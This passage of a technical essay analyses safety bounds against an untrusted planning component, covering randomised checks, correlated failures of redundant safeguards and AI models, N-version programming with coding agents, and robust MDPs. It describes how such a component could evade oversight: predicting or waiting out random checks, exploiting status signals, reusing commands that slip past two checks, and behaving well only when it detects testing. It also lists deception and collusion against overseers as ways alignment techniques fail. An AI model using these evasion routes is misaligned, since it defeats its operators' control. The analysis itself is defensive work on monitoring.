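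Ben-David and colleagues proved that this is a general limit. If some randomised algorithm is c-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then a deterministic c-competitive algorithm exists. Their proof treats the problem as a game in which one player makes requests and the other answers them. A position is winning if the requester can force the answerer's cost above the allowed multiple within a limited number of steps, whatever the answers. If the starting position were winning, the requester could beat every deterministic algorithm. A randomised algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so the requester would beat it on average too. That contradicts the assumption, so the starting position is not winning. From any non-winning position, every request has at least one answer that leads to another non-winning position, so a deterministic algorithm that always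 picks such an answer never loses.

The proof shows that the deterministic algorithm exists but gives no general way to find it. In some games, a program can carry out a randomised strategy with a ratio of 1, while no deterministic program achieves any fixed ratio. Randomness can therefore save computation against the strongest adversary, even though it doesn't improve the best possible ratio.

A second theorem covers the adaptive online adversary, which is between the other two in strength. If an algorithm is c-competitive against adaptive online adversaries, and some algorithm is d-competitive against oblivious ones, the first algorithm is at worst (c × d)-competitive against adaptive offline adversaries. RANDOM reaches this limit, with c = K and d = H_K. Since an adaptive online adversary is at least as strong as an oblivious one, if an algorithm is c-competitive against it, then some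 deterministic algorithm is c²-competitive.

Deterministic algorithms have since turned out to be better than that for a large family of problems. Paging is a special case of the k-server problem, in which one of k servers has to travel to each request. When Ben-David and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether a deterministic algorithm could always achieve a ratio of k. Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński (2026), in *The k-server conjecture is true*, proved that one can, whatever the distances between the locations of the requests and servers.

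The blind planner in the plant corresponds to the oblivious adversary. The planner with the status light sees more than either adaptive adversary because it learns the current draw as well as the earlier ones. A planner that learned each hour's state only after the hour ended would be adaptive in the sense used for online algorithms, but the bound would stay at 1% because the hours are independent, so past states don't help predict the present one. Earlier draws matter in paging because they determine what is in the cache now. They would also matter in the plant if an outage could last several hours.

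### Secret randomness as a defence

An operator can also add randomness on purpose. Suppose the operator can check the planner's commands in 90 of the 100 hours, and a check always stops a dangerous move. If the operator picks the hours at random and keeps them secret, a blind planner has a 10% chance of choosing an unchecked hour, and the bound on harm falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the planner knows the schedule, it moves in one of the ten unchecked hours, and the bound is 1%, the same as with no checks.

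Hiding the list is not enough to keep the schedule secret. The planner may notice that a check has started and wait for it to end, or it may be able to predict the draws. Most software produces "random" numbers by applying a fixed calculation to a starting value, the seed. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a component that knows the method and has seen a few past draws can try every seed on an ordinary computer. Cryptographic generators with long seeds resist this, unless somebody has the key. A hardware generator that just encrypted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on would pass any practical statistical test, but anyone with the key could predict every draw.

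The safest time to make the random draw is after the component has committed to an action. The operator can hold each command in a queue, then toss a coin to decide whether to check it before carrying it out. The planner then has no schedule to find when it chooses a command. The operator still has to make sure that the planner cannot influence the coin, and the plant has to tolerate the delay.

Repeated attempts weaken a random defence in a different way. Suppose a filter blocks a harmful request with probability 0.99, independently each time. An attacker who can send the same request 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, which is again 63.4%, without having to predict anything. A deterministic filter that wrongly passes 1% of harmful requests would give the same answer to the same request every time, so the attacker would have to find a different request. Lucas,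 Jagielski and colleagues make this case against random defences in machine learning in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), and add that such defences are harder to test. If the first blocked request locks the attacker out, the chance of getting through the random filter falls to 1%, because the attacker has only one attempt.

### Whether an ideal agent would randomise

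There is a simple argument that randomising is never necessary. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and picks the action with the highest expected utility. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between actions A and B, its expected utility is the average of their expected utilities. That average cannot exceed the larger of the two, so the better action is at least as good as the coin toss.

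In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this argument to a well-known algorithm that makes yes-or-no predictions by combining the advice of n experts. Each expert starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its weight after every mistake. The deterministic version follows the side with more weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, this version makes at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes. The randomised version picks a side with probability proportional to its weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes ten mistakes, the limits are about 34 for the deterministic version and 19 for the randomised one.

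Yudkowsky traced the apparent improvement from randomising predictions to a hidden assumption that the environment can't foresee the coin tosses. The deterministic version does worst when slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side, because it then errs for certain and the total weight falls by only about a quarter. A proof that covers every sequence has to allow for an environment that arranges this round after round. If the coin tosses are unforeseeable, the randomised version errs only about half the time in that situation. Its better bound no longer holds if the environment has a copy of the random numbers. Yudkowsky therefore expected the deterministic version to do better on ordinary data, where nothing is trying to exploit the predictor.

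In a safety analysis, the gap between the two bounds therefore measures the value of secrecy, as the gap between 1% and 63.4% does in the plant. Yudkowsky accepted that secrecy has value against an opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player facing a cleverer opponent should choose at random, preferably with a physical source of noise. The player wins only a third of the games on average, but any method the opponent can predict does worse.

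The Bayesian argument fails here because it holds the world fixed while the agent changes its policy. Suppose one guard has to protect two doors against an intruder who knows the guard's policy. A guard who always stands at the first door catches nobody, because the intruder uses the second, and the reverse policy fails in the same way. A guard who tosses a coin each night catches half the intruders. The average of zero and zero is zero, but the mixture achieves 50% because the intruder responds to the policy without seeing the toss. An intruder who can look before choosing a door brings the figure back to zero. (Later calculations for stochastic games find the best such mixtures systematically.)

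Defenders of randomisation add that the opponent doesn't need to be a superintelligence, only a better rock-paper-scissors player. They also argue that randomisation helps when there is no opponent. In a trial of a job-training scheme, random assignment keeps the choice of participants unrelated to other causes of higher earnings, including causes the researchers haven't thought of. A strict Bayesian would have to model all of those causes, which is unrealistic when the trial is meant to study something poorly understood.

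Another of their arguments comes from software design. If a program works on every input, engineers can check its requirement one input at a time. They can't do this if the program needs its inputs to follow a particular distribution, because no single input can show whether the distribution is right. And if program A calls B, B calls C, and C needs a certain distribution, then B and A usually have to guarantee it too. Likewise, in a safety analysis, a claim that the backup fails at random with respect to the planner's moves is a claim about everything that connects the two.

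The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes, thought that every randomised method has a better deterministic counterpart that takes more thought to find. Two recent results fit this view. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports a deterministic algorithm that finds the lowest-weight network connecting a set of points in time proportional to the size of the input, which previously only a randomised algorithm could do. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes a proof that randomness adds nothing to what algorithms can solve with a very small (logarithmic) amount of memory, and OpenAI has since released a computer-checked version, as Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes. Neither result helps the guard, whose difficulty is being predictable, because both concern problems in which a predictable method can still be right on every input.

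### Who learns each draw, and when

An analyst can test the second premise by listing every random quantity in the calculation and asking who learns it and when. The list should include quantities the defender introduced, and the answers should account for indirect ways of learning them, such as through logs, delays and shared files.

| Random quantity | How the planner might learn or steer it | Effect on the claim |
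| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup's state in the current hour | Status light, slow responses | Bound rises from 1% to as much as 63.4% |
| Backup's state in earlier hours | Error logs | None if the hours are independent |
| Backup's failure rate | Rough handling of the machinery | Bound rises to the highest rate the planner can cause |
| Hours in which the operator checks commands | Shared calendar, predictable generator | Bound returns from 0.1% to 1% |
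| Whether a run is a test or real use | Differences between the two settings | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over |

The last row applies to AI models that recognise when someone is testing them. The choice between test and real use is a random draw, and these models see its outcome before they act.

When the planner learns a quantity matters as much as whether it learns it. The operator can publish the list of checked hours after a run ends without weakening the bound for that run, but publishing the list an hour before the run starts makes the bound useless. If the next run uses the same schedule, publishing the list between the two runs makes the bound useless for the next run.

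If nobody can establish what the component knows, the analyst can assume it sees the random draw before acting, and so put the maximum inside the expectation. By the inequality at the start, the resulting bound also holds if the component does not see the draw. Ghanbarpour and Sankaranarayanan make this assumption in their control models, where the adversary picks the next state after the noise. For the plant, the bound under this assumption is 63.4%, so an operator who wants to claim a bound of 1% needs evidence that the planner cannot tell when the backup is down.

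## Independent failures and common causes

A planner that watches the status light causes harm in 63.4% of runs. Suppose the operator adds a second backup, so that a dangerous move causes harm only when both backups are down. If each is down in 1% of hours and their failures are independent, both are down in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of hours, and a planner that sees both status lights causes harm in about 1% of 100-hour runs. This figure depends on the third premise, independent draws, and a small departure from independence undoes much of the improvement.

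Two events A and B are independent if learning that B has happened leaves the probability of A unchanged. The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Correlation measures the departure from independence on a scale from −1 to 1. For two backups that are each down with probability p, it is

r = (P(both down) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The correlation between the backups' failures is 0 if the backups are independent and 1 if they are always down together. A positive correlation can come from a common cause, meaning one event or shared property that makes several safeguards fail together, such as a flood, a shared power supply, or a mistake in the manual that both maintenance crews follow.

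### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a single number, the beta factor (β). It is the share of each unit's failures that come from a cause that takes down every unit at once. The model treats the remaining failures as independent, so for two backups

P(both down) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

If two backups each fail with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a common cause that disables both, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108. This is almost 11 times the probability for independent backups, which is 0.01² = 0.0001.

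| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both backups down, per hour | Harm in 100 hours, blind planner | Harm in 100 hours, planner that sees both backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 0.11% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 1.0% | 63.4% |

Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, the risk that both backups are down doubles. When β is 10%, nearly all joint failures come from the common cause, so a third backup barely helps. The probability that all three are down is 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.001001. Giving the two existing backups separate power supplies would help more. If that lowers β to 1%, the joint failure rate falls by about four-fifths.

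The last row is the worst case. If two events each have probability 0.01, the probability that both happen is at most 0.01, however they are related. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence can still use this bound, but it is no lower than it would be without the second backup.

To estimate β, an operator needs records of joint failures, and good equipment produces few of them. It takes about 30,000 hours (3.4 years) without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that two backups are both down in at most one hour in 10,000. If each backup were down one hour in 100,000 and their failures were independent, both would be down one hour in 10 billion, and confirming that would take 3.4 million years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written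 programs fail independently at very low failure rates. They also find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify treating it as an axiom.

### Correlation over time

Independence between hours is a separate assumption from independence between backups. The single backup in the earlier example could still be down 1% of the time if its outages lasted ten hours on average. Each hour, it would then have a 10% chance of recovering if it is down and about a 0.1% chance of failing if it is up.

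| What the planner sees | Harm in 100 hours, independent hours | Harm in 100 hours, ten-hour outages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The backup's state in earlier hours only | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| The backup's current state | 63.4% | 10.4% |

Long outages help the operator against a planner that sees the current state, because the same amount of downtime falls in fewer runs. But they also make the error log more useful to a planner that can read it, because a backup that was down an hour ago is probably still down. Whether correlation over time helps the operator therefore depends on what the planner sees.

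Correlation between runs changes how harm is spread over the year. The earlier figure of 58% for at least one harmful run in a year assumed 87 independent runs. Now suppose that there is a 1% chance that a hidden defect keeps the backup down all year, and that otherwise it always works. The chance of any harm falls to 1%, but if the defect is present, a planner that always makes its move causes harm in all 87 runs. The expected number of harmful runs is 0.87 in both cases. (A mistake in the estimated failure rate also affects every hour at once, a problem for models with uncertain probabilities.)

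### Copies of one model

Suppose 1,000 plants each run a copy of the same planner, and each copy makes a certain mistake with probability p. If every pair of copies has correlation r, the variance of the proportion that make the mistake is

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n, with n = 1,000.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this by adding up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances. For m independent copies, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The n correlated copies are therefore worth

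n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.05, 1,000 copies are worth about 20. The limit for any number of copies is 1/r, which is exactly 20, so buying another million would add almost nothing.

If p is 1%, the operator should expect ten mistakes among the 1,000 copies with or without the correlation, but the correlation raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 22. Fifty mistakes at once, which would be practically impossible if the copies were independent, is less than two standard deviations above the average with the correlation.

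Measured correlations in language models are often much higher than 0.05. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten repeated ratings from one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most correlated model, doubling the number of ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123. Different models are also far from independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about two.

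The effective number describes the precision of an average. Neither it nor the pairwise correlations determine the probability that all the units fail together. For example, with three backups and β at 10%, one cause takes down all three with probability 0.001. If three separate causes replace it, each taking down a different pair with probability 0.001, any two backups are still down together with probability 0.00108, but the probability that all three are down together falls to about 0.00003. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly distinguishes errors that affect a whole panel of AI judges from errors that affect a vulnerable subgroup.

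Copies also share whatever training gave them. If training has produced a harmful planner, every copy is harmful, so for this property r is 1 and the 1,000 copies count as one. (Copies that deliberately coordinate are a problem of opposing players, which correlation doesn't capture.)

### Shared difficulty

Failures can coincide even if the safeguards share no faults and have no contact. Suppose one hour in ten is hot. Each backup is down with probability 5.5% in a hot hour and 0.5% in any other, which averages to 1%. Suppose also that, given the temperature, the two backups fail independently. Both are then down with probability

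0.1 × 0.055² + 0.9 × 0.005² = 0.000325,

more than three times the 0.0001 that the average rates suggest. A planner that can read a thermometer gains even more. By waiting for a hot hour, it raises its chance of finding both backups down to 0.3%, without seeing either of them.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops this idea for computer programs, with difficult inputs in place of hot hours. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work independently, their programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of θ(x)² over the inputs equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Unless every input is equally difficult, this variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

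*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives the general formula for a writer and a checker that may find different things difficult. The probability that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average error rates plus the covariance between their error rates. Ghanem argues that the covariance tends to be larger when the same family of AI models writes and checks the code, because a model tends not to flag the patterns it tends to produce. This is still a hypothesis for a pipeline in which models write, defend and test the code.

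*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of difficulty. Fifteen models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Once the average error for the question and the run was subtracted, repeated answers from one model were nearly uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 on measures less affected by extreme questions.

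If the safeguards tend to fail under different conditions, the covariance can be negative. Suppose one backup is replaced with a model that fails more often in the cold, and that a tenth of hours are hot and another tenth cold. Each backup is down 5.5% of the time in its own bad weather and 0.5% otherwise. Both are then down with probability 0.000075, which is lower than if they failed independently. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes two programs for a reactor protection system that had this property. One program's wrong outputs were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so they could never both be wrong on the same input.

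### Knight and Leveson's experiment

N-version programming applies the idea of a second backup to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. The case for it had rested largely on the assumption that independently written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people working separately still make similar mistakes in the hard parts of a problem. They also noted a similar problem in hardware, citing an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

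Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a trusted program.

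Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. At least three versions failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version, and these shared faults appeared at both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision.

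Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They called it a small classroom exercise with poor development methods and too little testing, and said that their own work at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had lower failure rates than the programs in any UCLA experiment with published rates. They added that the UCLA flight-control study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures coincided. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults doesn't establish independence. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected independence.

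I find the reply convincing on the narrow question of independence, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for other programs. Bishop suggests that the missile task may be close to a worst case because its logic hides errors. Suppose a program answers "yes" if any of several conditions holds. An error in one condition then shows only when all the others are false. If that happens on a tenth of inputs, and each of two programs has an independent 1% chance of an internal error, each visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail on 0.1 × 0.01² = 0.001% of inputs, ten times the rate expected if their visible failures were independent. The NASA task had little scope for this kind of masking, but coincident failures still limited the benefit of voting there.

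Voting helped in the missile experiment too. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three versions on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. The published rates imply that voting would have reduced failures several hundredfold if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson had claimed that reliability calculations that assume independence may be far too optimistic, but never that N-version programming was useless.

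Testing can also raise the proportion of faults that separate teams are likely to share, such as those that come from the specification. Bishop reports an experiment on reactor software in which 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the other faults, but ten of the 18 that remained came from the specification.

### The same test with AI-written programs

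AI coding agents have made it easy to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million further inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

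Most of the faults concerned two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The same mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

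Ron and colleagues nevertheless conclude that voting is useful. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But more than half of the single-version average comes from one program with 10,469 failures. Without that program the average is about 173, so voting improves much less on the other versions. Voting removed the failures peculiar to that program but not the shared ones, and the worst group still failed on 419 inputs, the same number as the coincident failures within each language.

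*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks, with 224 contest-style problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. If one program fails F of T tests and another fails G, they would be expected to fail FG/T tests together by chance. About 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than that, and about 72% did on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. This baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of the excess reflects shared difficulty. That makes it harder to tell why the programs fail together, but shared difficulty limits the benefit of voting as much as a shared bug does.

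A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and it fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model. Even the best combination of two models was right 97% of the time, slightly less often than the stronger of the two alone, at 98%.

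Failures that look different can also have the same source. Nogueira and colleagues inspected 34 partly correct programs for one problem and found 16 patterns of failed tests, most of which came from the same misunderstanding. An engineer who saw only the test results could easily have thought the programs were diverse.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even after accounting for company and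 architecture.

Later results are mixed. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested common sense. The most similar pairs of models all came from a group of weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found both high and low correlations among leading models. One group's deviations had an average correlation of 0.84 across 62 tasks after adjusting for difficulty, while those of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.09 with each other.

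Part of the disagreement probably comes from measuring different things. Kim and colleagues measure whether two wrong answers match, whereas the code study measures whether two programs fail the same tests. Mistakes in an answer key could also make accurate models seem to share errors, since they would all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. This isn't the main explanation in the study of numerical estimates, where removing the suspect items (5.5% of the total) changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

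For a safety calculation, a rise in the correlation between models' errors matters less than it might seem, because joint errors can still become much rarer. Suppose two weak models are each wrong 40% of the time and both wrong 25% of the time, while two strong models are each wrong 5% of the time and both wrong 3% of the time. The correlation is 0.38 for the weak pair and 0.58 for the strong pair. The danger is in multiplying the error rates as if the errors were independent. This gives a joint error rate of 16% for the weak pair, which is too low by a factor of about 1.6, and 0.25% for the strong pair, which is too low by a factor of 12.

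Combining models by vote doesn't avoid the problem of correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

### Alignment techniques that may fail together

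Safety researchers often propose to combine several imperfect techniques for making AI models behave as intended, an approach known as defence in depth. If ten techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which of these cases is closer to the truth. They judged seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

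- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- Capability: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.
- Evaluation: judging work is not much easier than doing it.
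- Generalisation: good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may make it fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from human feedback | Training rewards outputs that people prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI judges the outputs against written principles | The same five and collusion |
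| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter a model's internal representations | Deception, generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts without pursuing goals | Cost; capability and collusion are unclear |
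| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | Cost, generalisation |

The three techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current training methods share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai therefore think it risky to rely on them alone. They recommend more work on debate and representation engineering, which have mostly different weaknesses, and more willingness to use techniques that require more resources.

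Their analysis is a set of judgements, as they acknowledge, and some are inconsistent. They write in their discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. In the table, dangerous generalisation threatens representation engineering, but they later write that deception is the only one of the seven failure modes that does. This second inconsistency matters for their proposal to combine representation engineering with debate, because dangerous generalisation threatens debate too.

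A more basic objection is that we can't infer from a shared condition how strongly the failures are correlated. Suppose early deception has a 10% chance of occurring. If it always defeats both of two techniques, they fail together with probability at least 10%. If it instead defeats each one independently with probability 20%, it makes both fail only 0.4% of the time. The table would look the same in both cases. The choice of techniques also affects the result, since the three that overlap most are closely related. And Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for other reasons and which a developer would probably use as further layers.

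Even so, the table helps identify assumptions that a safety argument relies on more than once. A developer who multiplies the failure rates of the three cheap techniques needs to explain why early deception, for example, wouldn't defeat all three techniques.

### When the component chooses the inputs

A measured correlation describes how often safeguards fail together on a particular set of inputs. Ghanem describes independence as a property of a pair of safeguards under a given distribution, so two of them can be independent on one set of inputs and strongly correlated on another. Nogueira and colleagues saw the correlation rise when they moved from ordinary inputs to edge cases, even though nobody was trying to cause failures.

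Two checks that fail independently on a test set can still fail together every time if another component chooses their inputs. Suppose two automatic checks inspect the planner's commands, and each wrongly passes 1% of the 10,000 dangerous commands in a test set. Exactly one command gets past both, so the joint failure rate is 0.01%, as independence predicts, and the measured correlation between their failures is zero. But if each check always gives the same answer to the same command, a planner that knows which command got past both can keep sending it, and the joint failure rate becomes 100%.

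Even a test set with no joint failures would not rule out commands that get past both checks. It would show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.03% of commands like those in the test do so. If the planner has a billion dangerous commands available, up to about 300,000 could still work.

A planner that cannot steer the two backups does not choose when they fail, so a well-supported estimate of β remains valid even if the planner is hostile and can see the status lights. But for checks on commands that the planner writes, the operator needs either a proof that no dangerous command passes both checks or evidence that the planner cannot find one that does. Without either, the two checks do not improve the worst-case bound, however low their measured correlation.

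## Environments whose probabilities are uncertain

In the example so far, the plant's backup is down in exactly 1% of hours. Suppose instead that the operator knows only that the rate is between 0.5% and 3%. Then the fourth premise, that the probabilities are known, fails, and a bound on harm has to hold for every rate in that range.

| Backup's failure rate | Harm in 100 hours, blind planner | Harm in 100 hours, planner that sees the backup |
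| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 3.0% | 95.2% |

The bound for a blind planner triples, from 1% to 3%. For a planner that sees the backup, it rises to about 95%, which is too high to be of much use.

### Where the range comes from

A range like this is a simple uncertainty set, and most uncertainty sets come from data. Suppose the operator checks the backup in each of 440 hours and finds it down in six. If the hours are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.5% to 3%. If outages last several hours, the six bad hours may all belong to one outage, and the interval should be much wider. Without records, the limits may come from an expert or a manufacturer's specification, and the bound is then only as reliable as that source.

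The true rate can lie outside the range. If it is 5%, a blind planner causes harm in 5% of runs, and the 3% bound is wrong. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) include an exercise showing that a guarantee computed from an uncertainty set holds at least as often as the set contains the true probabilities. It can hold more often because some errors are harmless. For example, a true rate of 0.2% is outside the range, but the 3% bound is still correct.

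A standard 95% interval lies entirely below the true value about 2.5% of the time. Suppose the analyst takes 2.5% as the probability that the true rate is above 3%, and assumes that harm is certain in that case. The overall bound for a blind planner is then 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.03, or 5.4%. Nearly half of that comes from the chance that the true rate is above 3%.

Models with many unknown probabilities need wider intervals for each one. If a model has 50 unknown rates, each with a 95% interval, and the estimation errors are independent, the chance that all 50 intervals contain the true rates is only 7.7%. Using 99.9% intervals raises that chance to at least 95%. For the backup, a 99.9% interval would raise the upper end from about 3% to a little over 4%.

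### Nature as an imaginary player

To compare strategies in a Markov decision process (MDP), the analyst adds rewards. When the decision-maker picks action a in state s, the process moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and pays a reward r(s, a, s′), which can be negative. The value of a strategy π is its expected total reward

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward in step t and γ is a discount factor below 1. One way to read 1 − γ is as the chance that the process stops after each step.

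In a robust MDP, P can be any member of an uncertainty set U. The decision-maker looks for the strategy with the best worst case:

max over π, min over P in U, of R(π, P).

Researchers often describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, called nature, who knows the strategy and picks the most damaging probabilities that U allows. Like the adversary in the water-tank example, nature is only a way to cover every case.

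For an untrusted component, the claim from the first section becomes: for every strategy s of the component and every P in U, the probability of harm is at most e. Nature and the component now both work towards harm, so the analyst can treat them as one player. For a planner that sees the backup, this gives

V(t) = max over p of [p + (1 − p) V(t − 1)], with p between 0.5% and 3%.

V(t − 1) is never more than 1, so the largest p is always the worst, which gives the 95.2% in the table after 100 steps. The calculation takes more work when an opposing player also makes choices, such as an operator who decides when to service a machine.

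### The robust Bellman update

The standard way to solve a robust MDP is to work backwards from the end, as with the attacker's tree earlier. The rule for one step is the robust Bellman update:

new v(s) = max over a, min over P(s, a), of the expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′).

Suppose a machine is either sound or worn. While sound, it earns $10,000 an hour, and it becomes worn by the end of each hour with a probability between 10% and 30%. When it is worn, the operator can run it or service it. Running it for an hour earns $10,000 and leaves it worn, but with a probability between 1% and 5% it causes an accident that costs $300,000 and ends production. Servicing it for an hour earns nothing and makes it sound again. Only a few hours are left, so γ can be 1.

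With one hour left, a sound machine is worth $10,000, since wear no longer matters. For a worn machine, nature sets the accident rate to 5%. Running it is then worth $10,000 − 0.05 × $300,000 = −$5,000 and servicing it is worth $0, so the operator services it.

With two hours left, a sound machine earns $10,000 in the current hour. In the last hour, a sound machine is worth $10,000 and a worn one $0, so nature sets the wear rate to 30% to lower the operator's total. The sound machine is therefore worth $10,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $17,000 over the two hours. A worn machine is worth −$5,000 if the operator runs it now and $10,000 if the operator services it. The next update repeats the calculation with these new values.

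| Hours left | Sound machine | Worn machine, run now | Worn machine, serviced now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $10,000 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $17,000 | −$5,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | $24,900 | $4,500 | $17,000 |

An analyst who used the midpoint of each range would instead run a worn machine in the last hour. At the midpoint accident rate of 3%, running it earns $1,000 on average, more than servicing it would. If the rate is really 5%, running it loses $5,000 on average.

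When the process has no fixed end, the analyst can start from any guess and repeat the update. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 50 rounds reduce it to at most about 0.5% of its starting size.

### What rectangularity allows

The update treats each state separately. In the example, nature could set the wear rate of a sound machine without affecting the accident rate of a worn one. Uncertainty sets with this property are called rectangular, by analogy with a rectangle, in which any allowed x can go with any allowed y. Rectangularity has two main versions. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes state-action rectangularity as protection against an adversary that picks the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. Under state rectangularity, nature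 still chooses separately for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

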